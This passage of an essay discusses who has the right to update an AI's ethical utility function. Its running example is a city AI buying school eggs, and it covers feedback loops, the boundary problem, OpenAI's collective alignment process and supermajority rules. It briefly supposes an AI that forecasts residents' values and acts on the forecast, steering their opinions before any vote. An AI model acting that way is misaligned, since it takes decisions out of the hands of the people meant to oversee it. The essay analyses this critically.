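A better method would be to leave a random tenth of the schools to a human buyer. If parents at those schools gave hens a weight of 0.5 and parents at the other schools gave them 0.2, the AI probably lowered the weight by about 0.3. But parents talk to each other, and many use other AI systems. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that an AI-free baseline still exists, because AI may already have shaped behaviour that researchers record as purely human.

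Even with a clean comparison, the city would not know which weight to use. If the AI had raised the weight by giving parents accurate information about cages, going back to the other parents' weight would undo a correction. Carroll and colleagues make a similar objection to scoring an AI by the preferences people would have had without it.

Another approach is to trace opinions to their source, so that nobody counts an opinion repeated from the AI as new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this in a simulation where people repeat reports that came from an AI. The method reduced the average number of repetitions from 5.4 to 4.5 with one language model and from 5.0 to 4.3 with another. The gain is modest, and the simulation used a fixed rule for how people respond to the AI. Also, real residents often can't say where they got an opinion about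 hens.

### Several models and protected dissent

Using several AI systems could weaken the loop. In the lock-in model, if 100 people share one AI and both weights are 0.2, the factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. If five separate AIs serve 20 people each, the factor in each group falls to 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below the threshold. But an AI with fewer users may learn more from each of them. If each AI gave its users five times as much weight, the factor would be 4 again. For a similar reason, Qiu and colleagues expect personalised AIs to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

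The systems also have to differ from one another. Five models trained on the same web pages might all describe cages in the same reassuring way. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, whether AI advice becomes a monoculture depends partly on how few companies supply the models, how similar their answers are and how closely people follow them.

People can supply some of the variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AI agents that revised stories lost diversity, while networks of people and AI agents balanced creativity and diversity better. Rewarding originality can also help. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who wrote stories with an AI departed further from its text when they had an incentive to be original, and their stories were more varied as a group.

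The city could offer a prize for identifying considerations its function leaves out, though some residents would invent objections they don't hold. It could also publish the spread of residents' weights alongside the average. If the spread suddenly narrowed, officials would have a reason to investigate before the next update, though the narrowing would not prove that the AI had caused it.

### Training on the history of moral change

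Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, want AI to learn how values change, so that it doesn't entrench those of the present. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained two language models for each century, 18 in all, to stand in for the people of the time. A set of questions places each model's values on 19 dimensions. The researchers then give an AI three tasks:

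- **Follow:** keep up with the values of each century in turn.
- **Predict:** come close to the values of later centuries before seeing them.
- **Coevolve:** influence the simulated people while learning from them. The researchers train each century's stand-in on the AI's outputs, then compare the path its values take with what happened in history.

Freedman's jury, by contrast, adapts only after values have changed. Coevolve is the most useful of the three tasks here because it tests both how a training method affects people and how accurately it follows them. A method that scored well on Follow but badly on Coevolve would track people's values accurately while holding back their development.

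Progress is measured as closeness to the values of later centuries, so restoring slavery in the twenty-second century would count as progress. Most of the texts are in English, and enslaved people rarely wrote or published them. The stand-ins also started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so an AI that seems to predict modern values from a sixteenth-century stand-in may partly be reflecting that training.

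Predicting people's values can help make the prediction come true. Suppose the weight residents give to hen welfare rose from 0.2 in 2030 to 0.5 in 2040, and an AI forecast 0.8 for 2050 and started buying eggs accordingly. Ten years of lunches made with free-range eggs and explanations of why hens matter might well bring residents to 0.8. The forecast would then look accurate, even if residents would have stopped at 0.6 without it.

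## Who has the right to decide the updates

An AI that forecasts its society's values and acts on the forecast has in effect made the next update before anybody votes. A vote alone would not put the society's residents in charge, because somebody first has to decide who may vote and what the options are.

### Four powers over an update

Revising an ethical utility function involves four powers, which can belong to four different people or bodies:

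- choosing who takes part
- setting the agenda, meaning the questions people answer and the options they can pick
- approving the update
- vetoing the update, or reversing it later

Suppose that parents of schoolchildren make up 30 per cent of the city and give hen welfare an average weight of 0.3, while everyone else gives it 0.5. The AI switches to free-range eggs if the average weight is above 0.4. If the city asks only parents, the AI keeps buying cage eggs. If it asks everyone, the average is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44, and the AI buys free-range. The official who chooses the participants can therefore determine which eggs the AI buys, even if everybody answers honestly.

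The agenda can have the same effect. A ballot that offered weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would lead to cage eggs whatever the residents chose. A ballot could also offer every weight from 0 to 1 but leave out the question of whether an AI should buy school food at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats that question as the first point at which collective decisions matter, before anyone collects data or chooses what the system should optimise. The paper notes that a small number of people currently make most of the important design choices.

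A veto can give its holder most of the power to write a new utility function, even though it seems weaker than the power of approval. A mayor with a veto can't write the new function herself, but she can keep the old one in place by rejecting every draft until one suits her.

Legitimacy gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others. A body may be legitimate in exercising one power but not another. For example, an elected council may have the right to approve the weights, but its election doesn't make the list of options legitimate if the AI's manufacturer drew it up.

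### The boundary problem

Suppose the city has 100,000 voters and the villages around it have 30,000. Many villagers work on the egg farms and want a say in the function. In the city, 55 per cent of voters would exclude them, while 90 per cent of village voters want to be included. If only the city votes, exclusion wins by 55,000 to 45,000. If everyone votes, inclusion wins by 72,000 to 58,000. Each electorate would vote to keep its own membership, so a vote can't show which electorate is the right one.

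Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A democratic vote on who belongs to "society" presupposes an answer, because someone must first decide who can vote. Aliman and Kester want society, or a body representing it, to write the utility function, so their proposal also needs to define who belongs to society.

One common principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey a decision, and another gives it to everyone whose interests the decision affects. The villagers have no claim under the first principle, because the function binds only the city's kitchens. A farm worker who might lose her job has a strong claim under the second. Bachmann and colleagues favour the second, broader principle and count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the public.

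The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the broader principle, taken seriously, gives almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Whom a decision affects depends on what the options are. Every egg farmer in the region has something to lose if "no eggs at all" is on the ballot, but many have nothing to lose otherwise. Someone would therefore have to set the agenda before it was clear who was entitled to help set it.

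A milder version gives people more influence the more they stand to gain or lose. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups may deserve different weights, and want a democratic process to set those weights, perhaps a deliberative council with expert advisers. But somebody has to choose the council, which again raises the question of who should be included.

In practice, a society starts from a boundary that nobody chose democratically, such as a city limit. This need not make every later decision illegitimate. In 1918, a British parliament elected only by men gave many women the vote, so a badly drawn electorate can improve itself. It can also refuse to, as the city's voters would in the example, and outsiders then need to be able to take their complaints to a body that insiders don't control, such as a national court.

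Foreigners are the easiest outsiders to include because they can answer questions. For self-driving cars, *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) suggests that each country set its own function and that cars switch functions at the border. German passengers in the Netherlands would then have no vote on the weights that apply to them, just as German drivers there have no vote on Dutch speed limits. That seems acceptable for a visit, but the same lack of a vote is harder to defend for a chatbot that one company trains for users all over the world. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula, but the company still refines the Model Spec behind it internally.

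Children eat the lunches but can't vote on them. Parents usually speak for children, but they also pay for the lunches, so their interests can differ. The city could ask older children simple questions about fairness and animals, and publish their answers separately so that parents' answers don't outweigh them.

Nobody can consult future people, and their values will partly depend on what the present society does. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but has no veto. A commissioner with the same powers would influence the city's agenda. Keeping the function easy to change would also help future people, because they could decide for themselves.

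To represent the hens' interests, the city could give an animal welfare officer the right to put questions on the ballot or delay an update. However, residents who care little about hens could appoint an officer who agrees with them. Deciding who may vote also doesn't settle whose interests count. A city can owe something to hens without treating them as citizens, just as a legislature can protect infants without giving them votes.

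### The whole public

The best argument for asking every resident is that it gives everyone who lives under the function an equal say and prevents officials from biasing the result by choosing the participants.

The main objection is the time required. If 100,000 residents each spend two hours on an update, it takes 200,000 hours in total. People with two jobs or small children have fewer hours to spare, so those with more free time will have more influence.

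Cost is one of five objections that Himmelreich (2022) makes in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, a paper opposing calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that:

- the calls don't answer a real demand for legitimacy
- existing institutions already do much of the work
- participation consumes resources in ways that create new injustices
- the public can be morally short-sighted
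- participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the calls

Himmelreich would rather make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* counts him among those who would leave the task to existing political institutions.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight arguments against democratizing AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken.

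Himmelreich's objections are stronger for some systems than for others. A city council already decides what schools serve, so a separate assembly on eggs might well duplicate its work. But no legislature approves the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, so public participation there would duplicate much less. To assess the charge that the public is short-sighted, we have to compare it with whoever would decide instead, because a manufacturer can overlook hens just as easily. His objections are stronger against asking everyone about everything than against letting the public put a neglected question on the agenda or block an update it finds intolerable.

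### A random sample

A random sample costs far less. A few hundred residents could spend several days hearing from vets, farm workers and parents, and the city could pay them so that people with little money could afford to come.

The main objection is that the other residents never chose these people and can't remove them. A small sample can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 per cent of residents favour free-range eggs, a random sample of 100 will have a majority against them about 13 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people, this happens less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but 1,000 people are harder to brief.

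Deliberation makes the objection harder to answer. Once members of the sample have learned about hens, they no longer think like the rest of the public. That is the reason for convening them, but it also means the public may not recognise the result as its own.

Ireland dealt with this by dividing the powers. Parliament asked an assembly of citizens, chosen to represent the public, to consider the constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly recommended change in 2017, parliament drafted an amendment, and about two-thirds of voters approved it in 2018. A sample of citizens could likewise propose new weights for the kitchens and leave approval to a referendum, which would take each voter minutes instead of days.

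### Legislatures

Reed and colleagues, who include Kester, make the best case for legislatures. Legislators already write rules that trade safety against other goods, and the public can vote them out of office. Reed and colleagues want an international body to set the framework for self-driving cars' utility functions and national authorities to choose the values within it. Public consultation and simulations would come first. If the cars then behaved in ways the community wouldn't accept, legislators could adjust the function or withdraw the cars' permission to operate.

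Reed and colleagues oppose letting manufacturers set the function because cars could behave differently from brand to brand and depart from society's values. The developers they spoke to wanted clear guidance and didn't want to make these decisions themselves. Reed and colleagues also reject an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose between altruistic, impartial and egoistic driving. A passenger who picked the egoistic setting might cause the death of a pedestrian the car could otherwise have avoided, and developers would still have to define what each setting meant.

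The main objection to legislatures is that elections give voters only indirect control over any one weight. A resident may vote for a party because of its tax policy without approving of its position on hens. Organised interests can also exploit this. If cage eggs save each household €2 a year, few residents will write to the council about them, but a producer with a contract worth millions will send someone to every meeting.

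Reed and colleagues also want the function to represent "the will or need of society", and will and need can differ. If residents want a low weight on hen welfare only because they wrongly believe that hens feel little, a legislature that raises the weight may be correcting a mistake, but it can't defend its decision by saying that the public wanted it.

### Experts and developers

Aliman and Kester allow experts to stand in for society by estimating what everyone's utility functions would add up to. This is quick and cheap, and experts can consider evidence that most residents don't have time to read.

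The main objection is that experts may report what the public ought to want instead of what it does want. Suppose they estimate the residents' weight at 0.45 when it is 0.35. The AI then buys free-range eggs it would have rejected at 0.35. The experts may have been right about the hens, but the city asked them to predict the residents' weight, and they got it wrong. The city could catch such errors by also surveying residents in, say, every third round and comparing the results.

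Experts also disagree. Reed and colleagues consulted industry and road safety experts, among others, about when a self-driving car might exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement, and found deep disagreements even over simple traffic rules. Whoever picks the experts can therefore influence the estimate. Reed and colleagues also report that everyone in the audience at a 2021 conference on automated driving agreed, in an online poll, that safety should come before comfort and travel time. That priority may be sensible, but a conference audience is a poor guide to what the public thinks.

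Developers have the best practical case for deciding the updates, because they understand the system, can change it quickly, and see failures before anyone else does. But they also have a conflict of interest, because an update that is good for society may be bad for sales. Competition helps with this only if people can switch, and a child whose school lunches depend on a city's AI can't choose another city's.

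### Fair procedures and good results

Supporters of the different candidates defend their legitimacy on different grounds. Those who favor referendums or random samples of the public mostly appeal to fair procedure, which treats people as equals and gives them a reason to accept decisions they dislike. Those who favor experts or developers mostly appeal to good results, and those who favor legislatures appeal partly to each.

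An essay on democratizing AI from New Global Politics argues that sharing AI's benefits widely doesn't make it democratic, because democracy also requires a fair, free and equal way of making decisions. For example, a company could give everyone excellent free lunches without giving them a say in the menu.

Good results alone don't give anyone the right to decide. Suppose a stranger broke into the city's computer and changed the weight on hen welfare from 0.2 to the correct value. The function would be better, but the stranger would have had no right to change it. The philosopher David Estlund likewise argues that being correct doesn't give experts authority over other people.

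A fair procedure isn't enough either. Drawing a weight from a hat treats every resident equally, but nobody would want the city to choose that way, because people also want the choice to depend on reasons. A fair vote can also make the function worse, for example by lowering the weight on hens from 0.5 to 0.2 after a false rumour.

A good record gives a decision-maker some claim to authority when people can check the results. Experts who have forecast hen deaths accurately for ten years have earned the right to make the next forecast. But no one has a comparable record of judging how much weight hen welfare deserves, because the residents disagree about what would count as success. The case for a fair procedure is strongest on this kind of question, because the procedure lets people live under one utility function without first agreeing on the correct weight. However, this argument justifies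 the function only to the people who took part, which excludes the hens.

### From a survey to the Model Spec

At present, companies decide most updates to the values of large language models, but they can ask the public for advice. OpenAI, for example, ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a fuller attempt. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. The process went as follows:

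1. OpenAI picked requests on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. It generated four possible answers to each.
2. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, ranked the answers and explained the ranking.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that researchers could compare the document with public opinion.
4. Where the two differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the text.
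5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

Participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's knowledge of what people like. Researchers could test this by having it rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, they could conclude little about the document from the figure.

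In the fully automatic version of step 4, an AI model proposed changes, tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants', and kept those that did. This is pure tracking, since any move towards the participants' opinions counted as a success. A researcher also drafted changes after reading people's explanations. For one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the AI to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automatic method had missed.

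One adopted change concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text, which appears in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the political topic. ChatGPT may therefore write a speech on why a candidate is the best choice, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

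OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted the AI to be allowed to tailor political content more, but OpenAI refused because this risked manipulating individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards. The October 2025 text still bars both, with exceptions for sexual content in contexts such as science and art.

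There is a good argument for the refusal on political content. In one Model Spec example, a 41-year-old father asks the AI to change his mind about a candidate. The AI is supposed to offer information and general arguments but no tailored persuasion, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Participants considered each request on its own, so they had little reason to think of this risk. OpenAI may well have been right to overrule them, but nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether it was.

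The four powers were divided very differently from the way Reed and colleagues propose for cars:

| Power | OpenAI in 2025 | Reed and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who takes part | OpenAI | Government bodies |
| Setting the agenda | OpenAI | An international body, with public consultation |
| Approving the update | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Legislators and ministers |
| Vetoing or reversing it | OpenAI | Legislators, whom voters can replace |

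Aviv Ovadya and colleagues developed the Democracy Levels Framework to assess how democratically an organisation makes decisions. In Bachmann and colleagues' summary, its levels run from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. OpenAI's exercise was consultation. Participants could influence the text, but the company was free to ignore them and didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The public would have held more power if OpenAI had promised beforehand to adopt any change with, say, 70 per cent support unless an independent panel found it dangerous.

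OpenAI concedes that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy, and it published the participants' answers so that others can analyse them. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released a dataset that pairs contested requests with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so that researchers can see why a crowd preferred one answer to another. This could help outsiders criticise an update, but it doesn't let them block one.

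### Later changes and Anthropic's constitution

Public input has been less visible in OpenAI's later updates. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credited several improvements in September 2025 to the collective alignment process, but it mentioned no such process for the updates of October and December 2025 or August 2026. The October update expanded the guidance on mental health, and the December one added principles for users aged 13 to 17, most of whom are too young to vote. The August update clarified, among other things, how the AI should handle false premises. These changes may all be improvements, and the public may have influenced them in ways not recorded in the notes.

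According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording. They probably catch mistakes that a smaller group would miss, but they all work for the same company. In a 2026 post on training models to have beneficial traits, researchers at OpenAI wrote that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input", but the company's own procedure doesn't yet require either.

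In 2026, OpenAI's rules still banned political campaigns from using its products to produce individualised messages for distribution, even if a person checked each message first.

Anthropic also keeps the final decision. Its first published constitution for Claude, in 2023, drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes. In 2024, the company added a principle on disability rights that came from its experiment with a public constitution. For the new constitution of January 2026, it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

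This process gave experts a larger role and the general public a smaller one than OpenAI's survey did. Asking Claude may reveal passages that are unclear to it, but its opinions come partly from training on the earlier constitution, so its approval of a passage is only weak evidence that the passage is good. Feedback of this kind is at most consultation on the Democracy Levels scale.

### Protected rights

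A majority can use updates to harm a minority, no matter who approves them. Suppose 3 in every 100 pupils are allergic to eggs, and cooking safe lunches for them would make everyone else queue a little longer. Each allergic pupil's family would gain 3 points and every other family would lose 0.1. Across 100 families, the gains total 9 points and the losses total 9.7, so the allergic children would get no safe lunch under a utility function that adds up points.

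The usual remedy is a protected right, which removes the matter from the sum. The law could require a safe lunch for every child, no matter how much weight residents give to convenience. This protects allergic children from the majority but, like any hard limit, makes the function less responsive to residents' weights.

A right can also protect the wrong thing. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. This rule shielded a grave wrong from the kind of update that could have corrected it. The city could make the same mistake by guaranteeing its egg producers a market for twenty years.

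The Model Spec has a similar structure. OpenAI separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. It has also said that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the hierarchy. This protects users from sudden swings in opinion, but it gives the public the least influence over the most important rules.

Some defenders of majority rule may see no need for such protection because they trust the majority to recognise what is right. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley calls this "homogenizing democracy", which assumes that most people already hold the true ethical values and pushes minorities to go along. A city that calls every update a refinement could easily slip into this attitude and treat dissenters' values as out of date.

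### Supermajorities and fixed intervals

A supermajority rule requires more votes for a change than a simple majority. Suppose a random panel of 100 residents votes on each update. If the public is evenly split, a simple majority of the panel will approve the update by chance 46 per cent of the time. If the rule requires 60 votes, this falls to about 3 per cent. But when 65 per cent of the public wants the update, a 60-vote rule will block it about one time in eight, whereas a simple majority would almost always approve it.

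A supermajority rule protects the existing function, not necessarily minorities. If the rule requires two-thirds and 60 per cent of residents want to stop buying cage eggs, the other 40 per cent get their way. The city could instead let a simple majority add a protection and require two-thirds to remove one. This would suit the allergic children, but people can disagree about what counts as a protection. An egg producer might argue that cheap lunches protect poor families and that switching to free-range eggs would remove that protection.

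Fixed intervals guard against sudden swings by making everyone wait. The Dutch constitution combines waiting with a supermajority. Parliament first approves an amendment by a simple majority, then voters elect a new lower house, and both houses must approve the amendment again by two-thirds. A panic could change the text only if it lasted past an election. But if the city discovered in January that its new supplier's barns were overheating, the hens would need help before an update in December.

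OpenAI says that the Model Spec should evolve without becoming an "unstable moving target". One way to do both is to separate emergency powers from ordinary updates. An independent officer could stop the AI from buying from the supplier for 30 days, but only the residents or their council could change the weights. If the old function had the same fault, a person would do the buying in the meantime. Without the time limit, the officer could extend the suspension indefinitely and so veto anything the city decided.

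### Appeal and reversal

An appeal lets somebody challenge an update without winning a majority. The parent of an allergic child could ask a court or ombudsman to suspend a new function, and the villagers could show that the city had ignored the function's effect on their jobs. The person hearing the appeal must be independent of whoever approved the update. Appeals favor people with lawyers. If every appeal automatically suspended the new function, a producer could keep its contract for years by filing one complaint after another. The city could reduce this risk by suspending an update only when a judge found a serious and immediate danger.

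The city should keep each old function and a record of why it was replaced, so that it can reverse an update. Courts offer a model for deciding when to do so. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes precedent as requiring judges to follow some decisions they disagree with, though not absolutely. Its example of the disagreement this can cause is *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 case in which the United States Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The majority treated precedent as a norm that could give way, while the dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning the principle. Requiring strong reasons for reversals slows them down, but people will still disagree about whether the reasons are strong enough.

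Easy reversal makes bold updates safer, because the city can undo a mistake, but it also makes protections less secure. If a simple majority can restore last year's function at any time, a narrow change of opinion could remove the hens' protection in March, and another could bring it back in June. Farmers can't rebuild their barns every three months, so many would probably keep the cages.

Some effects of an update will remain even if the city restores every weight. The city can't bring back hens that a supplier has gassed, and residents may keep opinions they formed from a year of the AI's messages. The approval rule could therefore depend on how much of an update the city can undo. A simple majority might be enough for a month's trial in five schools, while a ten-year contract for cage eggs would need two-thirds of the council in two votes a year apart.
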